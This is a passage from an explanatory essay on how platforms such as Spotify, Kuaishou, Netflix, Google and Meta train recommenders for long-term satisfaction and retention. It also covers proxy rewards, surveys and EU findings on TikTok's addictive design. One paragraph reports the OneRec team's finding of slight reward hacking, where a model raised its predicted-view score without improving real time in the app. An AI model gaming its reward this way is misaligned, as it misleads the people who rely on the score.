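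The subtractions matter more for familiar shows. If someone plays a news podcast nearly every morning without prompting, recommending it again changes little, so it earns little credit. In an analysis of three podcasts, Maystre and colleagues found that recommendations often had the greatest predicted impact on people who were not listening much at the time. A system using the full formula would therefore tend to promote existing favourites less. On live traffic, the researchers tested only the version for unfamiliar shows.

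### What makes the problem tractable

One podcast recommendation has a tiny effect on a person's total listening over two months. Maystre and colleagues compare measuring this effect to measuring how a single unhealthy meal affects lifelong health. Their method requires several assumptions, but it avoids most of the noise by looking only at later listening to the recommended show.

- The total reward is a sum over shows. Each show earns 1 for every day on which the listener plays it.
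- Recommending one show instead of another doesn't affect listening to any third show.
- Once someone has tried a show, how she found it makes no difference to whether she returns.
- A listener's tastes and her history with a show contain everything needed to predict her future listening to it.

The third assumption lets the system learn from discoveries made through search and other parts of the app, which provide far more data than one row of recommendations. In a live test, predicted and actual return days matched almost perfectly, supporting the assumption.

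The second is the most doubtful. Maystre and colleagues acknowledge that a successful recommendation may displace other listening or encourage more listening, and that a bad one may lead someone to close the app. They leave these effects out to keep the system simple.

The researchers could estimate the difference between two recommendation policies far more precisely with their own method than with total podcast listening over 60 days. Using total listening, they still could not distinguish the difference from noise with 2.56 million observations. The standard error was more than 350 times that of their own method. Because standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, matching their method's precision would take over 120,000 times as much data.

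That comparison depends on the assumptions being true. Total listening is noisy partly because it includes everything else a person plays, but that also means it would capture any displacement of other listening. The method is more precise because it ignores information needed to tell whether a listener's habits became broader.

The paper's mathematical model also assumes that people leave Spotify at a constant rate, regardless of what it recommends, so it leaves out any effect of recommendations on retention. The system rewards recommendations that lead people to return to a show, which may or may not keep them on the service.

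### Fewer first listens, more listening

In the first live test, Spotify used a banner on the home page to recommend one show to each user. Editors in 12 markets had each chosen between 3 and 74 of the company's exclusive podcasts for the test. The control system picked the show the user was most likely to try, while the treatment system used the long-term score. All versions of the system picked the same show for 37% of users, so the researchers analysed the other 63%.

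As in the worked example, fewer people tried the recommended show under the long-term score. But over 60 days, total minutes spent listening to the recommended show rose by 81%, and the number of days on which people played it rose by 32%. Median minutes among people who listened also rose by more than 80%, so the increase wasn't due to a few devoted fans.

The second test lasted nine weeks and covered the home page row "Shows you might like", where tens of thousands of podcasts could appear. It measured podcast listening across the whole app. In the eighth week, people with the long-term ranking spent 1.7% more time listening to podcasts than the control group. Over the first six weeks, they spent 6.2% more time on newly discovered shows, and 5.4% more of them made a "lasting discovery", which meant playing a new show on at least three days and for at least two hours in total.

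The gain of 1.7% is much smaller than the 81% in the banner test because it covers all podcast listening, not just one recommended show. It is also better evidence that the system added listening, because total podcast minutes wouldn't have risen if the new shows had merely replaced other podcasts. The new shows could still have replaced music, which none of the reported measures cover.

The benefit also took weeks to build up, so a short test would have underestimated it. The 2019 podcast experiment, by contrast, produced a large immediate rise in streams that soon faded. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because Spotify kept the long-term recommendations running throughout the later one.

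### Judging a new show before two months have passed

A system that learns from two months of listening can't judge a show released last week. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) describes the dilemma. If the system waits for the full outcome, it recommends new shows for 60 days without feedback, but if it relies on a quick signal, such as whether people return the next day, it may favour the wrong shows.

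They solve this by predicting the full outcome from the data available so far. The system records whether each person who discovers a show plays it on each of the next 59 days. It learns from 200 older shows how activity on different days is related. It then forms a probability distribution over a new show's average activity across all 59 days, including those still in the future. It updates this distribution daily with the latest activity, both from people who discovered the show two months ago and from those who discovered it yesterday.

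With enough listeners, their behaviour in the first eight days accounted for half the variance in stickiness between shows, and in the first month for 95%.

An example with two new shows illustrates the effect on recommendations. Suppose stickiness averages 3.6 days across shows, with a standard deviation of 1.5 days. After eight days, one show's summary is one standard deviation above the average summary, and the other's is one below. Since the summary explains half the variance in stickiness, the correlation between them is √0.5, or about 0.71. The forecasts are therefore 3.6 ± 0.71 × 1.5, or about 4.7 and 2.5 days, each with a remaining standard deviation of about 1.1 days.

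The system chooses between shows by Thompson sampling, the method of random draws that Yahoo's researchers also studied. It would recommend the weaker-looking show about 8% of the time, in case its early listeners didn't reflect its long-term appeal. If one show were still a standard deviation above average after a month and the other a standard deviation below, the forecasts would be about 5.1 and 2.1 days, with a standard deviation of only 0.3. The system would then almost never choose the weaker one.

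McDonald and colleagues tested the method on records of 200 other podcasts, simulating 180 days of recommendations, and compared it with three alternatives. A system that waited for complete outcomes did badly for the first two months. One that used only second-day activity did about as well as the new method for a month, then stopped improving because it had settled on the wrong shows. The third, an unrealistic ideal, received every listener's full two months of activity immediately. The new method performed closer to this ideal than to the other two. It also did better than the realistic alternatives when one show in a smaller collection was replaced every day, as happens on a service with constant new releases.

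An extended version of *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) adds a mathematical bound on regret, the reward lost by not making the best recommendations. Most bandit theory shows that losses shrink as the number of recommendations grows. This is little help when complete results take 60 days, because even a million recommendations made today will produce no complete result tomorrow. The new bound instead depends on the mutual information between partial and final outcomes, which measures how much the early data reduce uncertainty about the rest. If the mutual information is high, the system can make good choices before any 60-day outcome is complete. If the early data carry no information about the final outcome, the bound is the same as for an ordinary bandit with delayed rewards.

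The extended paper also reports that using partial outcomes brought large benefits in a live test, and that the idea is now a core part of Spotify's recommender. Spotify's system explores items with a long-term reward, to find shows that people will keep playing. Google's system for new short videos instead explored using the predicted completion of a single video.

### Lasting habits and breadth

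It is unclear whether this objective makes listening wider or deeper. The reward is one point per show per day, so playing one show on ten days earns ten points, as does playing ten shows on one day each. Within a single day, the reward favours variety, because three hours of one show earn one point while an hour each of three shows earns three. Maystre and colleagues note that a different reward, with diminishing returns for time spent on the same item, would favour engagement with many items. Neither reward depends on a show's subject, so a true-crime fan's sixth true-crime podcast earns as much as her first science podcast.

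The live tests covered only shows that listeners had never tried, so every successful recommendation added a new show to their history. But the system picks the shows it predicts they will keep playing, given their existing tastes, and these may often be close to what they already like. It also gives up some first listens to get more return visits, so listeners may sample fewer new shows but keep listening to more of them.

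The effect on individual breadth depends on what the new habit displaces. Suppose someone plays four podcasts on five days each in a month, for an effective number of 4 shows. A recommendation leads her to a fifth show, which she plays on 12 days. If she keeps up the other four, her effective number rises to 4.6. If the new show instead takes three days from each of the others, it falls to 3.4. The system credits the recommendation equally in both cases because it assumes no displacement.

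Neither Maystre and colleagues nor McDonald and colleagues report how varied individuals' listening was. The rise in lasting discoveries shows that more people added a new show to their habits, which is one way of broadening what they listen to. But without data on the other podcasts they listened to, or the categories of the new ones, we can't tell whether their listening became more varied overall.

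The entropy that McDonald and colleagues report measures how widely the bandit spread its choices across all its recommendations on a given day. Early in the simulation, their method recommended a wider spread of shows than the second-day method or the ideal system did. As its estimates became more certain, it concentrated on fewer shows. The 2023 version doesn't personalise, so by itself it would eventually recommend the same few shows to everyone. Zhang and colleagues show how to add information about each user, which would allow the system to recommend different shows to different listeners.

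## Kuaishou: training a feed to bring users back

Kuaishou trained its short-video feed to bring people back to the app as a whole, whereas Spotify's podcast recommender earns credit when a listener returns to a particular show. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) describe Kuaishou's method, which the company had fully deployed by then, in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*. They call retention the ultimate goal of recommendation because it determines how many people use the app each day and, in their view, reflects user satisfaction.

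### Why retention is hard to learn from

A viewer might watch 60 videos over breakfast and open the app again at lunchtime. Each like or minute of viewing is tied to one video, so an ordinary ranking model can learn to predict it, but the return visit can't be attributed to any particular video. Cai and colleagues compare the problem to the game of Go, where it is hard to tell how much one move contributed to the result.

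Many things besides the feed affect when people return, such as events in the news. Return times differ between weekdays and weekends, and heavy users come back quickly whatever they have just watched. Data on a return also arrives only hours or days after the session. By then the policy in training differs from the one that produced the session, which worsens the off-policy problem that YouTube faced.

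### Weights instead of videos

Kuaishou's policy chooses videos indirectly, by setting the weights in a ranking formula. Other models predict eight reactions to each candidate video, including watch time, likes, follows, comments and visits to the creator's page, and the video's score is a weighted sum of these predictions. Each time the app requests more videos, the policy sets the eight weights, each between 0 and 4, and the app shows the six highest-scoring videos.

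Two predictions are enough to show the effect.

| | Watch-time prediction | Follow prediction | Score with weights 1 and 1 | Score with weights 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Video B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Doubling the weight on follows moves video B into first place.

Learning to set eight weights is far easier than learning to choose among billions of videos, but it gives the policy little control over the variety of topics a user sees. None of the eight predictions concerns a video's topic, and the formula scores each video separately, so it doesn't penalise six cooking videos in a row. The policy could broaden someone's viewing only by accident, for example if a higher weight on follows favoured unfamiliar subjects.

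### Time away as a cost

A session begins when the user opens the app and ends when she leaves. Its cost is the time until she opens the app again, and training tries to minimise the discounted total over all future sessions:

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

Suppose a viewer leaves at 10 in the evening, returns at 8 the next morning, leaves at 8:30 and returns at 12:30. The gaps are 10 and 4 hours. With γ at 0.95, as in the live system, their discounted total is 10 + 0.95 × 4 = 13.8 hours. If different weights in the evening had brought her back at 7, with the second gap still 4 hours, the total would have been 12.8. Training would favour those weights because their total is lower. Nobody can observe both versions of the same evening, so a second model, the critic, learns from many users' sessions to estimate the discounted total for any choice of weights.

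The discount factor γ, set at 0.95, applies once per session. If it applied at every request, the user's return after a session of 30 requests would count for only about a fifth of its value when the system evaluated the first request. The next 20 gaps between sessions carry about 64% of the total weight. The horizon is shorter for people who open the app more often, because those 20 gaps span two days for someone who opens it ten times a day and nearly three weeks for someone who opens it once a day. Both horizons are longer than the 4 to 10 hours of YouTube's 2019 system.

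#### Correcting for the user and the hour

The system divides each gap by a predicted gap to reduce the influence of things the feed can't change. A separate model estimates the probability *p* that the user will return within a cut-off time *c*, the 60th percentile of all gaps. The predicted gap is (1 − *p*) × *c*.

If the cut-off is 10 hours and the viewer has a 20% chance of returning within that time after her evening session, the predicted gap is 8 hours. The penalty for her actual gap of 10 hours is 10/8 = 1.25. If the chance is 60% after her morning session, the predicted gap is 4 hours, and the penalty for an actual gap of 4 hours is 4/4 = 1. The overnight gap is two and a half times as long as the daytime gap, but its penalty is only a quarter larger.

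Cai and colleagues cap this ratio at 3 to stop a few long absences from dominating training. In the example, returning 12 hours after the morning session is penalized as much as returning a month after it. Most returns come within hours, so the cut-off is probably a matter of hours too, and the penalty stops growing once a gap reaches three times the cut-off. The method is therefore better suited to making regular users return sooner than to keeping people from giving up the app.

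The researchers also trained separate policies for very active and less active users because the two groups have such different habits. This kept the very active users from dominating what the system learned about the less active ones.

#### Immediate rewards and a bonus for novelty

A return provides only one signal per session, so Cai and colleagues added an immediate reward equal to the seconds of watch time plus the number of likes, follows, comments and shares. They had found that these reactions tend to go with shorter gaps between visits. A second critic estimates future immediate rewards, and the policy weights both critics' estimates at 1. The system is therefore still trained for engagement within the session as well as for the return afterwards.

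The immediate reward includes a bonus for novelty. A neural network is trained to predict the output of a second, randomly generated network from the user's recent history, and the bonus is the size of its error. The error is large for kinds of history that were rare in training. The bonus therefore encourages the policy to explore situations that are unfamiliar to the model, which may not involve topics that are new to the user. For example, the policy could receive a large bonus for showing more videos about an obscure hobby to someone who watches nothing else.

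A further adjustment is meant to keep training stable despite the late signal. Cai and colleagues state that examples count for less when the new policy has moved far from the one that produced them. (Their printed formula gives such examples more weight, so it probably contains a sign error.)

### More visits, with no measure of breadth

The researchers first tested the method in a simulator built from Kuaishou's public data. The baseline was the cross-entropy method, which tries many sets of ranking weights and searches further around the best ones. Simulated users returned after an average of 2.04 days under the baseline and 1.89 under the full method. The average was 2.00 days under a simpler version that considered only the next return, and 1.96 under one that also considered later returns. Most of the full method's improvement over the simpler versions thus came from its other techniques,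 including the immediate rewards.

In the live test, Kuaishou randomly split users between the new method and the same baseline. The differences levelled off after about 100 days.

| Measure | Change against the baseline |
|---|---|
| Frequency of opening the app | +0.450% |
| Daily active users | +0.2% |
| Retention after one day | +0.053% |
| Retention after seven days | +0.063% |

These effects are small, but Cai and colleagues say that changes of 0.1% in daily users and 0.01% in retention are statistically significant on short-video platforms. For someone who opens the app ten times a day, a 0.45% rise means one more visit about every three weeks.

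Visits rose more than twice as much as the number of daily users, so more than half of the extra visits seem to have come from people opening the app more often on days when they would have used it anyway.

The gains grew slowly for 80 days and then sharply for 20. Cai and colleagues don't explain the jump, and a change elsewhere in the system may have contributed. The live test doesn't isolate the effect of training on return times, because the new policy was also optimized for watch time and interactions.

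None of the reported measures covers breadth, although Kuaishou could have calculated it from the same logs. The researchers also didn't ask users whether they were more satisfied.

### OneRec: back to immediate reactions

Kuaishou's newer recommender, OneRec, is a single generative model that does not use a weighted ranking formula. *OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced it together with a reward model to judge its output. In the version that *OneRec Technical Report* describes, the main reward is a "preference score", which a neural network calculates for each user and video. The network learns from clicks, views, likes and similar reactions how to combine them for that user. The score covers reactions to the video itself, so return visits are no longer part of the main reward.

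The OneRec team also tried a simpler reward, the predicted probability that a user would view a video. In one live test, people with the new model spent 5.2% more time watching than people with the old system, but they watched 15% fewer videos, each for about 24% longer. Most of this difference existed before reinforcement learning, which widened it a little. The team warns that such a result doesn't necessarily mean better recommendations. When the preference score was the reward instead, adding reinforcement learning raised watch time, time in the app and the number of videos viewed, all by 0.2% to 0.7%.

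In another test, a change to the training method raised the predicted viewing probability, which was used as the reward, by 5.6% but time in the app by only 0.04%. The team attributes this to slight reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without equally improving what the score is supposed to represent. The team calls its reward design "still very rudimentary".

OneRec wasn't trained on return visits, but Kuaishou measured retention. When a reward model chose among OneRec's outputs, "7-day lifetime" rose by 0.05% on the main feed and 0.08% on the lighter app's feed. In the industry, this term usually means the number of days a user is active in a week. Kuaishou considers 0.01% significant. These gains aren't directly comparable with those of 2023, because the measure is different and the old system may already have included the return-time method. But they suggest that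 a platform can improve retention without training on it.

The report's evidence about breadth is mostly indirect. Without extra filters, OneRec gave more exposure to "viral content farms", accounts that mainly repost and clip other people's videos. The team reduced the reward for such videos whenever their share exceeded a target, which cut their exposure by 9.6% while watch time stayed stable. This is evidence that a platform can correct the mix of content with little loss of watch time, but the change targeted only one type of creator and may not have widened the range of subjects users saw. The team lists "distribution balance" among the measures that improved, but the main live results cover time, views and interactions.

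*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a successor that also learns from users' actual reactions to its recommendations, partly to avoid reward hacking. The new system adjusts the reward for video length so that long videos don't score better just for being long. The main benefit the paper reports from this change is again more time in the app.

### Value or habit

Retention is a better sign than watch time that users value a feed. Autoplay can add another minute to a session, but a person who has left the app has to decide to open it again. If she keeps coming back when she has other things to do and other apps to use, the feed is probably giving her something she wants. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self decides whether to return. Google made a similar assumption when it counted casual users becoming core users as a success.

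But opening an app can become a habit. Someone who reaches for the phone in every queue produces the short gaps between sessions that Kuaishou's method rewards, whether or not she enjoys the videos. A satisfying video might even lengthen the gap. If a viewer finds a good recipe, spends the evening cooking and returns the next day, the method scores that session worse than one that ends on a cliffhanger and brings her back in 20 minutes.

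How long people keep using the app is better evidence of value than how soon they return, because people may reopen it within the hour without thinking, but anyone still using it after a year has had many chances to reconsider. The gains in one-day and seven-day retention are therefore somewhat more reassuring than the larger gain in visits, though habit could explain them too.

#### Frequent opening as a warning sign

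European regulators have treated the measure that Kuaishou raised most, how often users open the app, as a possible sign of harm. On 6 February 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding against TikTok under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026). It criticised TikTok for disregarding "important indicators of compulsive use", including how often users open the app and how much time minors spend on it at night.

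The finding concerns TikTok's assessment of its own risks. The Commission objected to the combination of infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender, but didn't claim that every frequent user is a compulsive one. The changes it wants include effective screen-time breaks and an adapted recommender. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes a TikTok spokesperson who called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

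On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer-protection law that still needs the agreement of Parliament and Council (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). This proposal and the KIDS Act, a September proposal on children's online safety, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026).

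The think tank ITIF (2026) objects that the Commission has no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction, and that it confuses addiction with attention and engagement. ITIF argues that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use might also cover books and television. The objection has some force for Kuaishou's results, because a rise in visits alone doesn't show whether users are returning out of compulsion or enjoyment. For the same reason, it doesn't establish that users are more satisfied, which Cai and colleagues assume.

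*Who Is Accountable for Society's Addiction to Scrolling?* (2026), a pair of newspaper commentaries in the state magazine Beijing Review, notes that regulations in China, where Kuaishou is based, already prohibit addictive algorithm models and require platforms to let users turn off personalised recommendations. One commentator complains of a gap between these rules and actual products. The other calls for early warnings of "abnormal user retention". Issuing such warnings would require deciding when retention, which Kuaishou tries to increase, has become too high.

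#### Repetition as a separate harm

A second preliminary finding deals more directly with narrow consumption. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, raises the concern that the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, which can be harmful when the repeated subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that investigators analysed around 20,000 videos and deliberately focused on content that was legal and within TikTok's rules. They concluded that TikTok's "dispersion" techniques for varying the feed don't work, and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly.

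Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes that TikTok acknowledges in its 2025 risk report that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see and that recommender systems may contribute to extended use. But TikTok supports its rating of the remaining risk with figures on videos it removed for breaking its rules. Isola observes that these figures can't show whether someone still gets a fifth video on the same theme, because dispersion applies to videos that don't break the rules.

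Reducing repetition might not reduce compulsive use. Several of Google's exploration trials increased the number of topics people watched and how often they visited. A similar change at TikTok could address the November finding but raise how often people use the app, which the Commission named as a warning sign in February, so regulators would need to measure both repetition and frequency of use.

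As of late 2026, neither finding is final. The Commission opened its investigation in February 2024. According to IT-Online, TikTok can examine the evidence and reply, and a final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) counts the November finding as the fifth in the case and notes that TikTok has so far faced no far-reaching consequences.

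Martin also reports that the Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want instead of signals such as viewing time. The proposed KIDS Act would bar platforms from relying on engagement signals alone when recommending content to children. Kuaishou's return-time reward is based on a longer-term outcome than viewing time, but using it still means inferring what people want from their behaviour without asking them.

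## Netflix, YouTube and Meta: rewards that stand for satisfaction

Kuaishou could train on return visits because its logs record them, but no log records whether someone is glad to have watched a series. To optimise for satisfaction, a platform therefore needs a proxy reward, a quickly observed signal used in place of a slow or unobservable goal. Netflix builds its proxies from members' reactions to each title. Google and Meta have also used surveys, and since October 2026 Facebook has let people describe their interests in their own words.

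### Why Netflix doesn't train on renewals alone

In *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024) call retention their "north star" but consider it impractical to optimise for it alone. Renewal is a slow signal, because a member decides about once a month, after many recommendations. It is noisy, because people also cancel when money is short or a favourite series ends. It is also insensitive to most changes in satisfaction, because a member who is nowhere near cancelling can have a week of poor suggestions and still renew.

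Suppose 2% of members cancel each month and a better recommender would reduce that to 1.95%. A standard test would need about 1.2 million members in each group to detect the difference reliably. Working out which recommendations caused the drop would be even harder.

The simplest proxy for satisfaction is whether a member plays what the system recommends. This signal is available immediately, but optimizing for it too heavily will promote clickbait. Netflix therefore looks at several reactions to each title, such as playing it, finishing it and rating it. For example, a reward might give 1 point for a play, 3 for finishing, 2 for a thumbs-up and −4 for a thumbs-down. A series a member finishes and gives a thumbs-up would earn 6 points, one she abandons would earn 1, and one she finishes but gives a thumbs-down would earn 0, despite the hours she spent watching it.

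Netflix calls the process of revising such formulas reward engineering. The team forms a hypothesis about what indicates satisfaction, writes it into the reward, trains a new recommender and runs a live test. (Tang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward innovation for long-term member satisfaction*, gave an earlier overview of this work.)

Finishing a series can take weeks, and many members never rate what they watch. If Netflix waited for every reaction, its recommender would be out of date and especially poor at recommending new titles. A second model therefore predicts the missing reactions from those already received. Suppose a member has watched three episodes, and the model estimates a 60% chance that she will finish the series, a 20% chance of a thumbs-up and a 5% chance of a thumbs-down. With the points above, the expected reward is 1 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 − 0.05 × 4 = 3. If she keeps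 watching and her chance of finishing rises to 95%, the reward for the same recommendation rises to about 4.

Spotify forecasts return days for new podcasts for a similar reason. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that these predictions still depend only on the reactions observed so far. But this approach lets the team reason about a simple formula based on finishing and ratings, and leave the complicated patterns of early viewing to the prediction model.

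### When a proxy can replace the goal

Proxy outcomes, or surrogates, come from medicine, where a trial might measure blood pressure instead of strokes because strokes take years to occur. The standard condition for using one is that the treatment affects the goal only through the proxy. In a test of two recommenders, once we know a member's proxy value, knowing which recommender she had should not help us predict whether she will stay.

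Suppose the proxy is finishing a recommended series. Under the old recommender, 40% of members finish one each month. Of these, 95% renew, compared with 90% of the others. A new recommender raises the share who finish to 50% by favouring short, forgettable series.

| | Old recommender | Forecast for the new one | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members who finish a series | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Renewal rate among them | 95% | 95% | 93% |
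| Renewal rate among the others | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Overall renewal rate | 92% | 92.5% | 91% |

The forecast assumes that each group's renewal rate stays the same. But both groups' rates fall because the new recommender also affects retention directly, by offering members fewer series they care about. The proxy rises by ten percentage points while retention falls by one.

A proxy can also fail because it never influenced the goal. Perhaps keen members both finish more series and renew more often, but finishing doesn't affect whether they renew. Raising the share who finish to 50% would then leave renewals at 92%. Data from the old recommender would look the same whether or not finishing affected renewals, so the platform needs an experiment that measures renewals directly.

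Netflix often finds that a model with better offline scores fails to improve live measures of long-term satisfaction, or even lowers them. Pan and colleagues usually attribute this to a proxy reward that is poorly aligned with long-term satisfaction. They recommend refining the reward until the live results are positive, then launching the model. This makes sense if the reward caused the problem, but repeated attempts can also produce a positive result by chance. If a team tests ten useless rewards, each with a 2.5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one appears to work is 22%. Repeating the test on the winning version would guard against this.

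### Early signs of frequent use

In a 2022 study, Wang and colleagues searched Google's logs for proxies by following low-frequency visitors for five months and testing which early behaviours predicted who would become a frequent visitor. The candidates included the variety of topics people consumed, how often they repeated items, how much of each item they finished and how soon they returned to different pages.

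Given one person who became a frequent visitor and one who didn't, the model identified the frequent visitor 69% of the time using only their first four weeks of behaviour, compared with 50% for guessing. Among people who had consumed similar numbers of items at the start, this fell to between 57% and 63%, so part of the original result reflected how much people already used the service.

Two behaviours were consistently among the best predictors: the entropy of a person's topic shares, and how soon she returned to the home page and found something that held her attention. Wang and colleagues argue that a behaviour is more likely to be a cause if it predicts well across different samples of users. But a hidden factor such as enthusiasm for the service would be present in every sample, so this check can't rule it out.

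The live tests are stronger evidence. The entropy reward, described earlier, improved enjoyment and a proxy for visiting frequency. The home-page reward multiplied an item's ordinary reward by 11 if the user soon returned to the home page and engaged well with something there. In its test, visiting frequency rose, mainly among infrequent visitors, and people consumed more satisfying items.

The home-page result is less surprising because returning to the home page is a large part of visiting frequency. The entropy result is more relevant to breadth because it suggests that rewarding variety can bring people back, though variety may not be why they returned. The new reward changed which items people saw, and better items could have increased both variety and visits.

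Frequent visitors also developed deeper interests. As infrequent visitors became frequent ones, the share of their topics they returned to repeatedly rose from 15.3% to 46.9%. Heavier use alone would push this share up, but people also repeated a larger proportion of individual items.

### Learning from the few who answer

Viewing data can't show whether someone finished a video out of pleasure or inertia. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2021) therefore added survey answers to the kind of recommender that YouTube introduced in 2019, in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*. (The paper comes from Google but doesn't name its platform.) People rated an item from their recent history on a scale of 1 to 5. Across more than two million rated interactions, they tended to get further through items they rated highly, but items finished to the same extent received quite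 different ratings.

Only about 2% of people responded, and the survey covered a sample of what they consumed, so about one interaction in thousands had a rating. Most ratings were high, perhaps because people prefer to answer about things they enjoyed. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people are satisfied, and 3% of the satisfied people respond, compared with 1% of the others. The platform receives 18 positive answers and 4 negative ones, so 82% of answers are positive although only 60% of people are satisfied.

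To fill the gaps, the researchers trained a network to predict the probability that a person would rate an item 4 or 5. This imputed score is based on the recommender's summary of the user, the item, its creator and how long the user spent on the item. Because low ratings were scarce, the network learned best when each counted three or five times as much as a high one. The researchers then adjusted the predictions to match the actual mix of answers, which undoes the effect of the extra weight but doesn't correct for who responds. In the example above, the average prediction would be 82%, not 60%.

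The recommender's reward is engagement multiplied by the imputed score, except that items with a score below 0.75 get no reward. Suppose a viewer watches one video with a score of 0.7 for 10 minutes and another with a score of 0.9 for 6 minutes. Simple multiplication gives rewards of 7 and 5.4, which favors the first video. With the cut-off, the rewards are 0 and 5.4. In live tests, both methods reduced unsatisfying engagement, but only the cut-off significantly increased satisfying engagement.

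The main test ran for over a month and compared the new candidate generator with one that learned from engagement alone.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Satisfying engagement | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfying engagement | −0.93% |
| Five-star survey answers | +0.48% |
| One- and two-star answers | −1.89% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissals | −3.03% |

The first two measures depend on a separate model that also predicts survey answers, so they may share the reward's errors about people who never respond. Likes, dislikes and dismissals are a useful check because the imputed score didn't use them. They are consistent with the survey results, and bad experiences fell by more than good ones rose.

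Christakopoulou and colleagues don't report how varied people's consumption was. The cut-off could discourage variety. Suppose unfamiliar topics satisfy people 70% of the time on average, and the network has too little data to tell which ones will suit a given viewer. It would score all of them at about 0.7, so none would produce a reward, even those the viewer loved.

### Which question to ask

The wording of a survey determines what kind of satisfaction a recommender is optimized for. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks people how well a video matches their interests. Users said that 48.3% of the videos Meta's older rules identified as matching their interests did so. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%. It also found 66.1% of the matching videos, up from 45.4%. Unlike the Google team, Meta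 weighted the answers to correct for differences in who responds.

Facebook Reels now modestly boosts videos with a high predicted match and demotes those with a low one. In tests with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports better retention and a shift from generally popular videos toward niche ones.

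Recommending more niche videos could widen the range of videos seen across all users, but the survey question may limit the range each user sees. A football fan who loves her first chess video could truthfully answer that it doesn't match her interests. Meta lists more diverse recommendations as future work.

*Retentive Relevance*, by another group of Meta researchers (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues), compared three questions, each about a video that a large social media platform had just recommended. The researchers then tested whether the answer improved a prediction of who would return the next day.

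| Information added to the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% |
| How well the video matched the person's interests | 78.2% |
| Whether it was worth her time | 78.0% |
| How likely she was to return for more posts like it | 83.0% |

Only the last question improved the prediction significantly. Facebook still improved retention by training on interest matches. One well-matched video may have too little influence on the next day's visit to improve a prediction, but better matches throughout a feed can add up.

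Bakhshi and colleagues also tested a ranking system that promoted videos likely to make people say they would return. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by only 0.03% (±0.026 percentage points), while "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6%. The fall in negative feedback suggests that the recommendations improved, but the question about returning is a doubtful measure of satisfaction. Someone who opens an app compulsively can truthfully answer that they are very likely to return. The question's phrase "more posts like this" also favours repetition.

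### When a stated wish conflicts with later behaviour

Surveys cover videos the system has already chosen, while controls let people request something else. Facebook's earlier "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons temporarily changed the ranking of a reel and similar ones, according to Meta's *New Ways to Discover and Personalize Facebook Reels* (2023).

In October 2026 Facebook introduced broader controls for its main feed and Reels, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*. People can add or remove topics, or tell a chatbot what they like. When they mark a post as interesting or uninteresting, Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked about it. Facebook adjusts its recommendations immediately.

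But a person may later watch something they asked Facebook not to show them. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, notes that Facebook combines written instructions with its existing signals, so an instruction doesn't automatically override behaviour. Postoria's guide for brands, *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (2026), adds that Meta's announcement gives no formula for weighing the two.

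Suppose the system scores disaster videos at 0.5 for one user and gardening videos at 0.4. She asks for fewer disaster videos, so the system subtracts 0.2 from their score, which puts gardening first. Then a flood hits her town and she watches several reports about it. This raises the score for disaster videos to 0.65, or 0.45 after the deduction, so disaster videos return to the top of her feed even though she never withdrew her request.

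Trattner proposes that an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated duration unless the user changes it, while a milder "show less" could still adapt to the user's behaviour. This seems a reasonable compromise, since a deliberate instruction is more likely than another hour of viewing to show what a person wants on reflection, but can also go out of date. TikTok, by contrast, doesn't promise that its topic controls will remove a subject entirely.

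Such controls can broaden a feed, for example when someone asks for pottery videos and gains a new interest, or narrow it when someone removes three topics. They don't replace exploration, because people can only ask for subjects they can already name.

### Preferring one's own side

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) examined what might happen if a feed followed people's stated preferences. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets from Twitter's engagement-based feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants answered questions about these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see similar ones.

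The table shows how the engagement-based feed differed from the chronological one. The unit is the standard deviation of each measure in the chronological feed.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Preference for the tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
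| Preference for the tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

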